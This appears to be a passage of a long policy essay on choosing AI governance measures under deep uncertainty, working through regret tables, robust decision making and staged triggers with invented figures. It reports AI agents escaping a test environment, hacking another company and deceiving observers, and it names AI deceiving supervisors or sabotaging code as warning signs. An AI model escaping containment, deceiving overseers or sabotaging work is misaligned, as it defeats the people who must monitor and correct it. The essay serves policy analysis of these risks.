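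A well-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which plan it selects. Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth plan, Halt, which stops all work on frontier AI and loses 22 in the manageable world and 15 in the severe one. The smallest loss in the severe world falls from 25 to 15, so the maximum regrets become 85 for Wait, 25 for Prepare, 20 for Restrict and 22 for Halt. The planner switches from Prepare to Restrict, although neither plan has changed.

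The switch is odder still because, once Halt is on the list, Restrict no longer has the lowest expected loss at any value of p. Halt beats it whenever p is above 16.7%, and Prepare beats it whenever p is below 54.5%. An official who wanted Restrict could get it by proposing a halt that the minister was sure to reject. To guard against this, a planner should fix the list of options before calculating any regrets, leave out plans that nobody could carry out, and check whether removing an option changes the answer.

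The rule is also sensitive to the size of the losses. If all three severe-world losses in the original table were 40% higher, Prepare's maximum regret would be 21 and Restrict would rank first. The same change would only move the break-even probabilities to 2.3% and 46%. I therefore trust the break-even probabilities more than the regret ranking.

### Using a range of probabilities

A planner can also work with a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out conditions under which a person chooses as if judging each option by its lowest expected benefit over such a set, then picking the option for which that figure is highest. With losses instead of benefits, the planner picks the plan whose highest expected loss is lowest.

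If the set runs from 0.12% to 20%, the highest expected losses are 20 for Wait, 9.6 for Prepare and 21 for Restrict, so the choice is Prepare. Expected losses rise with p under all three plans, so the result depends only on the top of the range and not on the sceptics' estimate. Extending the range to 55%, to include the most worried participant, changes the choice to Restrict. Using a range from 0% to 100% is equivalent to using the worst-case rule.

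*Maxmin* reasoning is cautious by design, and a committee may first want to know what its members already agree on. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs it with a stricter test, where one option beats another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the set. Prepare beats Restrict at every probability between 0.12% and 20%, so both camps can reject Restrict. Neither Wait nor Prepare beats the other across the whole range. A minister who chooses Prepare can then truthfully say that both camps' estimates count against Restrict, and that the preference for Prepare over Wait rests on additional caution.

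### Splitting the decision

Sometimes a planner doesn't have to give everyone the same policy. Suppose a health service with 100 similar hospitals is deciding whether to let AI agents manage prescriptions. Using them everywhere might save up to 300 lives a year or cost up to 100. Manski's formula for the share of hospitals that should adopt the agents is

share = M(adopt) / [M(adopt) + M(don't adopt)]

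M(adopt) is the most that adopting could gain over not adopting, and M(don't adopt) is the most that not adopting could gain over adopting. The share of hospitals that adopt is 300/400, or 75%. If the agents turn out good, the 25 hospitals without them miss the chance to save 75 lives. If they turn out bad, the 75 hospitals with them lose 75 lives. The maximum regret is 75 lives, compared with 100 for adopting everywhere and 300 for adopting nowhere.

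If the service assigns hospitals at random, it can also compare the treatments as an experiment and change the share each year as results come in. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. People often object that it treats equals unequally. He replies that every patient has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, though he accepts that patients end up with different treatments.

In theory, the same method improves on Prepare, because applying Restrict to 39% of AI development and Prepare to the rest would cut the maximum regret from 15 to about 9. But this assumes that restricting 39% of development gives 39% of the protection, and a single unrestricted developer might be enough to cause the whole disaster. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes an exception for policies with large fixed costs, and a limit that works only if everybody obeys it raises a similar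 problem. The river town's two-metre wall failed for this reason. Splitting suits research grants and the adoption of AI by many similar organisations much better than it suits controls on frontier development.

### When the disagreement stops mattering

The break-even point between Wait and Prepare has a simple general form. If preparing costs c in the manageable world and prevents b of damage in the severe one, it is worth doing when

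p > c / (c + b)

In the table, c is 2 and b is 60. Suppose the government finds a version of Prepare that costs only 0.05 and still cuts the severe loss from 100 to 40. The threshold falls to 0.05/60.05, or about 0.08%. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% and the median concerned participant's estimate of 20% are both above that, so both should now choose this version, even though their estimates differ by a factor of about 170.

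The formula also gives the most each camp should pay, b × p/(1 − p). This is 0.072 units for the median sceptic and 15 for the median concerned participant. If one unit is worth £10 billion, the sceptic would spend up to about £720 million and the concerned participant up to £150 billion. The most confident sceptic in the 2023 study, at 0.0001%, would spend at most £600,000, so even a cheap plan won't persuade everyone.

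A low-cost measure must also be effective enough to win over both camps. If the 0.05 version prevented only 6 units of damage, the threshold would be 0.8% and the median sceptic would reject it. Evidence that a measure works can therefore help the camps agree as much as evidence about the risk can. Which real measures are cheap and effective enough is a separate question.

The choice of plan also depends on which outcomes count as "severe". For the 2023 study's wider set of outcomes, which included mass death and misery, the two camps' medians by 2100 were 7.6% and 35%, both within the range where the original Prepare is best. Some of these outcomes are less bad than extinction, so a loss of 100 may be too high, but if severe losses are half as large, the threshold is still only 6.25%. A planner who asks only about extinction may overestimate how far apart the camps are on policy.

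### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Real decisions involve many more than two possible futures. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research institute RAND, tests plans against thousands of them. The method grew out of arguments at RAND about computer models of combat. When British ships sailed for the Falklands in 1982, doubters challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. They declined, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert and colleagues later used models that can't predict outcomes to find the conditions under which a plan fails.

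Ordinary policy analysis asks people to agree on the assumptions first and then works out the best plan. Robust decision making starts with the plans:

1. The planner and the interested parties list the policy levers they control, the uncertainties they don't, the models that connect the two to outcomes, and the measures of success.
2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, without saying how likely any of them is.
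3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate a plan's failures from its successes.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, compare what each version gives up, and run the test again.

A small version of the loss table shows how this works. In this version, preparations sometimes fail, so Prepare loses 90 in the severe world instead of 40. Developers sometimes evade restrictions by moving abroad or hiding their work, so Restrict loses 80 instead of 25. The planner accepts a regret of up to 15. The last column shows a revised plan, explained below.

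| Regret in each future | Wait | Prepare | Restrict | Prepare with a brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | 0 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Severe, preparations work, restrictions hold | 75 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Severe, preparations work, restrictions leak | 60 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Severe, preparations fail, restrictions hold | 75 | 65 | 0 | 10 |
| Severe, preparations fail, restrictions leak | 20 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

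Prepare is acceptable in every future except the one where preparations fail and restrictions would have held. Planners could cover that future by keeping Prepare and also building the legal and technical means to restrict AI quickly. If doing so adds another 2 units of loss but limits the severe loss to 35 wherever restrictions hold, the revised plan is acceptable in all five futures.

The numbers in this plan are invented, so its passing the test doesn't show that a real one would. A real agency would have to show that it could apply the brake in time, and the list of futures should also include a rapid, secret advance inside a laboratory. But the exercise replaces an argument about the chance of catastrophe with the narrower question of whether the brake would work in time, which engineers and lawyers can study.

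Planners can leave probabilities until the end, after they have compared policies across many futures. In an early application of this approach, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. They ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs through 1,611 futures, all consistent with the previous 50 years of economic history. Taxes alone did best only where climate damage was low or markets took up new technology easily. The combination did better elsewhere, and did only slightly worse where it came second. The researchers then did a break-even calculation with two probabilities instead of one. They charted which policy was better for each combination of the two, so that people with different views could find their own position on the chart.

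### A test on the Colorado River

The US government has recently used these methods on a hard and bitterly disputed problem. The rules for running the Colorado River's two great reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026, and experts can't agree on how likely different amounts of future rain and snow are. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how analysts tested the alternatives. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes.)

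The analysts combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060. They scored each alternative by the share of futures in which it met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. They then used an algorithm to search for the feature of the river's flow that best predicted failure, testing dry and wet spells of different lengths.

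Under the alternative known as Supply Driven, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, the worst decade on record. The plan would therefore probably fail if those conditions returned, and planners can see this weakness without estimating how likely such a drought is.

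The Bureau also put a version of the analysis online. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had designed 356 strategies. Some of that work shaped the official alternatives. But the method couldn't guarantee a good option. In its draft summary, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not be enough.

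The analysis couldn't produce an agreement either. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the seven states had not reached consensus by July, after four years of talks, and the government dropped the idea of adopting long-term guidelines like those of 2007. The analysis could show the states when each plan would fail, but they still had to decide who would give up water. AI planners should expect the same trouble deciding who bears the burden of a restriction.

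### What people have tried for AI

No one seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for frontier AI policy. The published work mostly recommends the approach or borrows parts of it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that the approach could repair broken conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public at a time of rapid change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early, scale their response up and adjust it as conditions change. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, proposes using existing software to generate thousands of AI scenarios.

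The most detailed proposal is in Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha says that plans built on a forecast tend to end in gridlock if people can't agree on the forecast, or in overconfidence if they agree and it turns out wrong. Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their planned response to each scenario, and the authority would look for gaps and clashes. People who disagree about the risk can still take part, because they only have to say how they would respond. One scenario is a model that copies itself out of its laboratory but fails to improve itself, which doesn't fit neatly into either column of the loss table.

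RAND has tested responses with human players instead of simulations. Girven, whose team runs the exercises, reports 52 sessions using nine AGI crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one scenario, in which players acted as senior national security officials and recommended a response. Exercises like these can reveal that officials lack an option they need, but unlike a set of 1,200 simulated futures, they can't map the conditions under which a policy fails.

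The harder obstacle is the lack of a reliable model of what each plan would do. Engineers know how a reservoir responds to a dry year, even if they don't know how many dry years are coming. Nobody understands nearly as well how a licensing law would change the behaviour of AI developers, or how well preparations would work against a highly capable system. Analysts could still run several rival models, including one that Narayanan and Kapoor would accept and one consistent with *AI 2027*, and look for plans that do tolerably well in both.

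### Disputed futures and disputed losses

Planning without probabilities still takes judgement, because somebody has to choose the futures. In the five-future table, Wait is acceptable in one future and Restrict in three. If the analyst splits the manageable world into four, according to whether preparations and restrictions would have worked there, Wait is acceptable in four of the eight futures and Restrict in three. This reverses the ranking without changing any of the losses. A planner should therefore focus more on the conditions in which a plan fails than on the share of futures in which it succeeds, and should let each camp add its own futures.

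A reader of the forum post *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* similarly objected that the choice of futures is arbitrary. The reply was that this is true, and that planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would do harm, but that researchers have developed ways to select relevant scenarios. Those methods help, though judging which scenarios are plausible brings back a rough kind of probability.

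Very large losses can dominate the decision even when the planner uses probabilities. Some people count the loss of all future generations, which could make the severe world a million times worse than the table assumes. Restrict would then have the lowest expected loss whenever p was above about one in 830,000, and even the median sceptic would have to support it. The same reasoning can also count against restriction, because someone can just as easily imagine a tiny chance that it leads to permanent tyranny or blocks a discovery that would have saved humanity. A planner can ask for a specific mechanism and some evidence before adding any such loss to the table, and can check whether the decision depends entirely on that loss.

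Less extreme disagreements about losses also matter. A concerned adviser who puts the risk at 20% and still favours Restrict may be consistent. Restrict is the best plan at 20% if the severe losses are five times as large as in the table, or if they are only one and a half times as large but preparations would prevent almost none of the damage. Knowing which of these the adviser believes is useful because tests and exercises can provide evidence about preparations but not about the value of the future.

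The figure of 25 for Restrict in the severe world may be the most doubtful in the table. It assumes that restriction prevents most of the harm even when AI is dangerous. But a country that restricts alone might face rivals with stronger systems, and its hospitals and network defenders might lack the tools they need. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop on how governments should prepare, lists economic and military decline from slow adoption among the main dangers of AI, alongside misuse and war. If these effects raise Restrict's loss in the severe world above 40, Prepare is better in both worlds, and Restrict can't be justified however likely the severe world is.

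Two recent RAND papers explore alternatives to choosing between racing and restricting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its options open. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as part of competing well. Both are closer to Prepare than to Restrict, but neither rules out a restriction that rivals also accept. Such a restriction might lose much less than 25 in the severe world, so a planner should give restricting alone and restricting by treaty separate rows in the table.

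## Finding measures that both camps support

People who disagree about the entries in a loss table may still support the same measure. To find such measures, a planner can list candidates and ask each camp what benefits and drawbacks it expects from each one, given its own view of AI. The planner then keeps the measures that both camps consider worthwhile.

### Four measures on trial

Suppose a severe outcome would do £1 trillion of damage, and that the median sceptic gives it a 0.12% chance and the median concerned participant 20%. The effects in the table below are invented. "Everyday value" is what a measure is worth, after its costs, even if AI never becomes very dangerous. A measure's total worth to each camp is its everyday value plus the camp's probability of a severe outcome times the damage the measure would prevent if one occurred.

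| Measure (£ million) | Everyday value | Severe damage prevented | Worth to the sceptic | Worth to the concerned person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of AI accidents | +50 | 5,000 | +56 | +1,050 |
| An office that watches only for runaway AI | −20 | 10,000 | −8 | +1,980 |
| Licences for the leading developers | −3,000 | 100,000 | −2,880 | +17,000 |
| Subsidies for models that anyone can download | +2,000 | −50,000 | +1,940 | −8,000 |

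Both camps support only the accident reports. The reports do some good whichever camp is right, so they are worth having at any estimate of the risk. Choosing a measure for this reason also protects the planner from false agreement like that of the two officials, who backed a licensing law because each expected a different result from it.

The sceptic rejects the watching office, even though it is cheap. If the office also tracked fraud committed with AI, and that work was worth £30 million, its everyday value would rise to £10 million and both advisers would support it. A planner should try redesigning a measure before dropping it. Real advisers will also disagree about the first two columns, so each camp should fill in its own.

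Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar test in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They sort ways of building resilience into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies, because these would help whatever happens with AI. Such policies include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes promoting competition and open models, would help only if AI is a normal technology. They recommend cautiously pursuing those measures too, while getting better at changing course.

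### An attempt to find disagreements

The best evidence that the other camp would accept Narayanan and Kapoor's list comes from an essay the two published in Asterisk in November 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

The essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen looked there for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find almost none. Carlini drafted a list of agreements from conversations with the others, and the group rewrote it until everyone accepted it.

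Some of the agreements are forecasts about what the group calls strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. The group expected AI to spread gradually until strong AGI exists, because automating one part of a job leaves people as the bottleneck in another. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view would have failed if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. The group also thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

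The others are about policy:

- Governments and companies should fund research on alignment, and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
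- Governments should build enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The agreement among these six people does not bind either camp. None of them wants an immediate halt to AI development, and none opposes transparency rules, so the group did not include the people hardest to satisfy. A government that wants to know how far the agreement extends should put the same list to advisers with more extreme views.

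### The forecasts a year later

The benchmark forecast is holding up well. 80,000 Hours' summary of a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, notes that AI had already exceeded what METR's main test of how long a coding task it can complete could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

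Both sides expected AI to be unable to make independent scientific discoveries in early 2029. That forecast failed within a year, when AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. It may still hold for sciences that, unlike mathematics, need a laboratory. AI also remains weak at some kinds of research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

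Because both sides made this forecast, its failure does not obviously favour either. But the *AI 2027* team had only "barely" agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so the miss is less awkward for them. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He could hardly make the same forecast today, because automation by that date would make early 2029 look very different from 2025.

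The agreement on policy has held up better, since few of the measures depend on slow progress. The case for treating every AI system as possibly misaligned became stronger in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period and tried to deceive people who might notice them. Faster progress also makes audits and government expertise more useful.

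Two of the agreements are less secure. The rule about critical systems covers only current AI. *AI 2027* says it may make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under control, so the two sides could later disagree about when that has happened. Support for wider use of AI is also easier to defend while AI works mainly as a tool. Agents that can break into another company's computers make wider use riskier to recommend, although the same models can help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems.

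### A possible addition to the list

Since 2025 the two sides have moved closer on what to do about self-improving AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In a Substack note that September, he went further, arguing that a closed loop of self-improvement without human involvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. He still doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, but thinks it could cause people to lose control of AI.

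Leading developers hold a similar position. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Narayanan quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

Both sides could therefore support a ban on such a loop if they can agree on what counts as oversight. A company could assign one employee to approve thousands of experiments a day and truthfully say that a person was involved. Narayanan wants enough points of human contact for people to understand and steer the process. Kokotajlo also objects to the speed, which even an attentive supervisor might not change. A planner could ask both of them how many decisions a person must make, how long each decision must take, and what the supervisor must be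 able to stop.

### What an audit can publish

Agreement on a word like "audit" can hide the same kind of problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

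The concerned camp has cause to take that reason seriously, since it doesn't want rivals to speed up. But a sceptic who distrusts both the company and its critics can't check the conclusion without the evidence. METR was at least allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

Companies can also publish figures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Before a government assumes that both camps support audits, it should ask them what auditors may see, what they may publish, and who can overrule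 a redaction. One compromise is to let a few government specialists read the unredacted report.

### Agreement about goals

RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement at a more general level. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their future, and enough stability among rival powers to give people time to work out that way of living. A summary from Fudan University describes the approach as centred on "agency and optionality", or keeping the ability to choose and options to choose from.

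Almost everyone in both camps would accept these goals, so the goals don't help much in choosing between measures. Supporters of licensing, for example, will say that it keeps people in control of AI, while opponents will say that it hands control to a few companies. The RAND paper is more useful as a reminder of rivalry between states, which the joint essay leaves out. A measure that both camps like at home could still fail the stability test if it alarmed a rival. A secret government programme to monitor AI laboratories, for instance, might look from abroad like a secret programme to build AI.

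### The tools for slowing down

Building the means to slow AI development is easier to agree on than slowing it, but harder than disclosure. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no reliable way to slow down together.

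In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) notes that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. The river town's council similarly laid foundations without building the wall. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

A sceptic may still object to the price. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial hardware for verifying a slowdown at several billion dollars. With the figures used above, the median sceptic expects only £1.2 billion of severe damage (0.12% of £1 trillion), so hardware costing £4 billion would not be worth buying even if it prevented all of that damage. A £20 million design programme would be worth funding if it prevented just 2% of the damage. The sceptic could therefore support researching the tools but not installing them.

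Sceptics may also fear that people will use a brake once they have one. Less than two months after the statement, Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and other major developers backed him, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. President Trump opposed it, warning that tighter safety rules could help China, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. The concerned camp sees the quick change as evidence of how urgent the tools were, while sceptics see it as evidence that a request for an option can soon become a request to use it. A government that wants support from both camps should specify in advance who may apply the brake and on what evidence.

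### Two plans for using the brake

The *AI 2027* team set out what it would do with such tools in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026. The authors present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. As Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours, the plan has four principles:

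1. Governments buy time by banning rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability.
2. Companies publish nearly everything about their research.
3. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead.
4. Countries can undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapses, for example through switches that let a rival disable new data centres.

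The second and third measures have much in common with Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of openness and competition. The two sides disagree on the first and fourth. A sceptic sees little reason to delay useful technology for ten years, and even less reason to let a foreign government switch off a data centre.

Even supporters don't think the plan is safe or likely. Its authors give a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. The economy in the story also roughly doubles every year, so the change would hardly feel slow.

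The concerned camp is itself divided over some of the contested measures, and some of its members want a complete halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, whereas *AI 2040* would have companies publish their methods.

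### The case against restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor object to strong restrictions for reasons beyond cost. Their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it burdens people who aren't responsible for it, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

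They point to the US government's attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s. Officials restricted exports, proposed a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. The restrictions eventually fell, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also describe tools that for years have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

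These examples support openness only where defenders can act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, for a time, teenagers could take down major websites on the early internet. In a similar period, engineered viruses might kill a great many people before defences caught up. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences at the later steps of an attack, such as obtaining materials, where they want governments to screen orders and control access.

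They do not oppose every restriction. They call export controls on chips modest, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their main practical claim is that AI has no physical bottleneck, like enriched uranium, that governments can guard. Kokotajlo's team disagrees, estimating that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect.

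Both can be largely right because they describe different tasks. Training a new leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Once someone has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Chip controls might therefore slow the arrival of new abilities, but they can't recall abilities that have already spread. Scher and colleagues admit that cheaper training would make the controls less effective even at slowing new abilities.

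| Measure | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits, whistleblower protection | Shared | They expose ordinary harms as well as hidden dangers |
| Government expertise in AI | Shared | Every other policy needs it |
| Alignment research, and no AI control of critical systems | Shared for now | Current systems are unreliable |
| Ban on self-improvement without oversight | Possibly shared | The sides have yet to define oversight |
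| Tools for slowing AI | Depends on the price and on who controls them | Research on them is cheap, but installing them is not |
| Licences and limits on open models | Contested | They might contain a dangerous system but would concentrate power |
| A slowdown or halt | Contested | The cost is large if AI stays manageable |

### Does a small risk settle the matter?

A planner might try to extend the shared list by arguing that a 1% risk of extinction already calls for the same response as a 25% risk. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they call a 10% risk unacceptable. They note that governments impose strict safety rules against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly, such as those from nuclear power. Those dangers have a likelihood below 0.1%, so on this argument even the median sceptic's 0.12% would justify strict rules.

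That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks 0.12% is too small to act on. But governments let nuclear plants operate under strict rules, so the comparison does not show that they should halt AI. A measure is worth taking at both 1% and 25% only if its break-even point is below 1%. Of the plans in the earlier loss table, only the cheapest version of Prepare qualifies.

### Too weak for one camp, wasteful for the other

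The concerned camp may object that the shared measures would mostly help people observe a catastrophe rather than prevent it. Scher and colleagues think that preventing superintelligence is the only acceptable course, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align it. *AI 2027* also expects ordinary controls to fail against AI that is far more capable than humans. If the shared measures cut a 20% risk by a tenth, the remaining 18% would still be intolerable to most people who believed the original figure.

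The best reply is that stronger measures depend on these. A government can't verify a treaty without staff who understand what happens in a data centre. Kokotajlo's own list of things to do now includes whistleblower protection and government expertise, alongside contested limits on how much computing power companies may use for research. Political support matters too, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty does not yet have it. However, politicians could pass an audit law and consider the problem solved. The law's supporters can reduce this risk by saying publicly which dangers it does not address.

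Sceptics may complain of waste instead. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that everyday benefits, such as fewer successful cyberattacks and better evidence about faulty products, justify the cost of most of these measures. This is convincing for accident reports and security testing, but less so for audits designed only to detect signs of an AI takeover. Poor design can also cancel out the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the complaint that some existing AI rules are so heavy that they create a "runaway bureaucracy". A government could start with the largest developers and stop requiring reports that nobody uses.

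Measures that both camps support may still not be carried out. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. How much this delay matters depends on which camp is right. If AI is a normal technology, an audit law that takes three years to pass and staff will still be useful when it starts. If Kokotajlo's median date is right, the law will start about a year after AI has taken over the research that the auditors were supposed to inspect.

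## Committing in stages and setting triggers

A government can adopt the measures that both camps support now and leave the contested ones until it knows more. Waiting helps only if the government will learn something useful while it can still act, and has decided in advance how it would respond.

### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose a minister puts the chance of a severe world at 10% and has chosen Prepare from the earlier loss table. Prepare loses 2 if AI stays manageable and 40 if it turns severe, an average loss of 5.8.

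Evaluators are also watching for a warning sign, such as AI systems that regularly deceive their supervisors. In a severe world, the sign appears 80% of the time, early enough to act on. In a manageable world, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. The overall chance of a true alarm is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If the sign appears, the minister's estimate should rise to 8/12.5, or 64%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 2.3%.

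Once the sign appears, the minister can order a late pause in frontier development. Including the cost of the preparations, this loses 12 if the alarm was false and 28 if the world is severe. At a risk of 64%, pausing loses 22.2 on average and carrying on loses 26.3, so the minister should pause. Adding up the true alarms, false alarms, missed dangers and quiet outcomes gives the expected loss of the whole plan:

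0.08 × 28 + 0.045 × 12 + 0.02 × 40 + 0.855 × 2 = 5.3

No fixed plan does as well. Preparing and never pausing has an expected loss of 5.8. Pausing at once, which again loses either 12 or 28, has an expected loss of 13.6. If one unit is worth £10 billion, being able to change course is worth about £5 billion, so the minister should pay no more than that for the evaluators and the power to pause.

That gain can easily disappear. Pausing is better than carrying on only when the risk is above about 45%, so a false-alarm rate of 11% or a hit rate below 37.5% would make the sign useless. If the sign comes too late for a pause to help, the expected loss returns to 5.8. If a minister can't tell early warnings from late ones, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile only if at least 47% of true warnings come in time. Otherwise, false alarms add more expected loss than timely pauses prevent.

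The sign would also raise the median concerned participant's estimate from 20% to 80%, but the median sceptic's only from 0.12% to 1.9%. The sceptic would need two more independent signs of the same quality before supporting a pause. However, the amount someone should spend on preparations rises in proportion to their odds, which the sign multiplies by 16, so the sceptic's limit for the preparations in the earlier loss table would rise from about £720 million to £11.5 billion. The two camps could agree beforehand to expand preparations after one sign and to pause only after several.

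### Plans with a sell-by date

Planners in the Netherlands faced a similar problem with rivers and rising seas. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts from each measure's "tipping point", the point at which it stops being good enough. The date when a measure reaches that point is its "sell-by date". Planners track quantities called signposts and take the next action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

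The planners draw the options like a metro map, with stations marking where they can switch from one policy to another. In one of the paper's examples, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Two of them work for a century in every scenario. A third lasts only about five years, so choosing it means paying for another change soon afterwards. The fourth lasts a century except in one climate scenario, where it would need replacing. The map shows which choices allow a later switch, even when nobody knows which scenario will occur.

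This approach suits people with different timelines because they can agree on the tipping point while disagreeing about its date. Both sides might accept, for example, that human review of AI-written code stops being an adequate safeguard once reviewers can no longer spot sabotage. One side may expect this to happen in 2027 and the other in 2060, but they can monitor the same tests of reviewers and prepare the same replacement safeguard.

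The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time, which is how long it takes to put the next measure in place. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and a government needs 18 months to set up a pause. The trigger must then be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the government has already passed the law and installed the equipment, and needs only three more months, it can wait until the ability reaches about 70% of that level. A very early trigger is likely to give more false alarms, so preparing ahead of time also makes the decision to pause more accurate.

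### Moving the deadlines on the Thames

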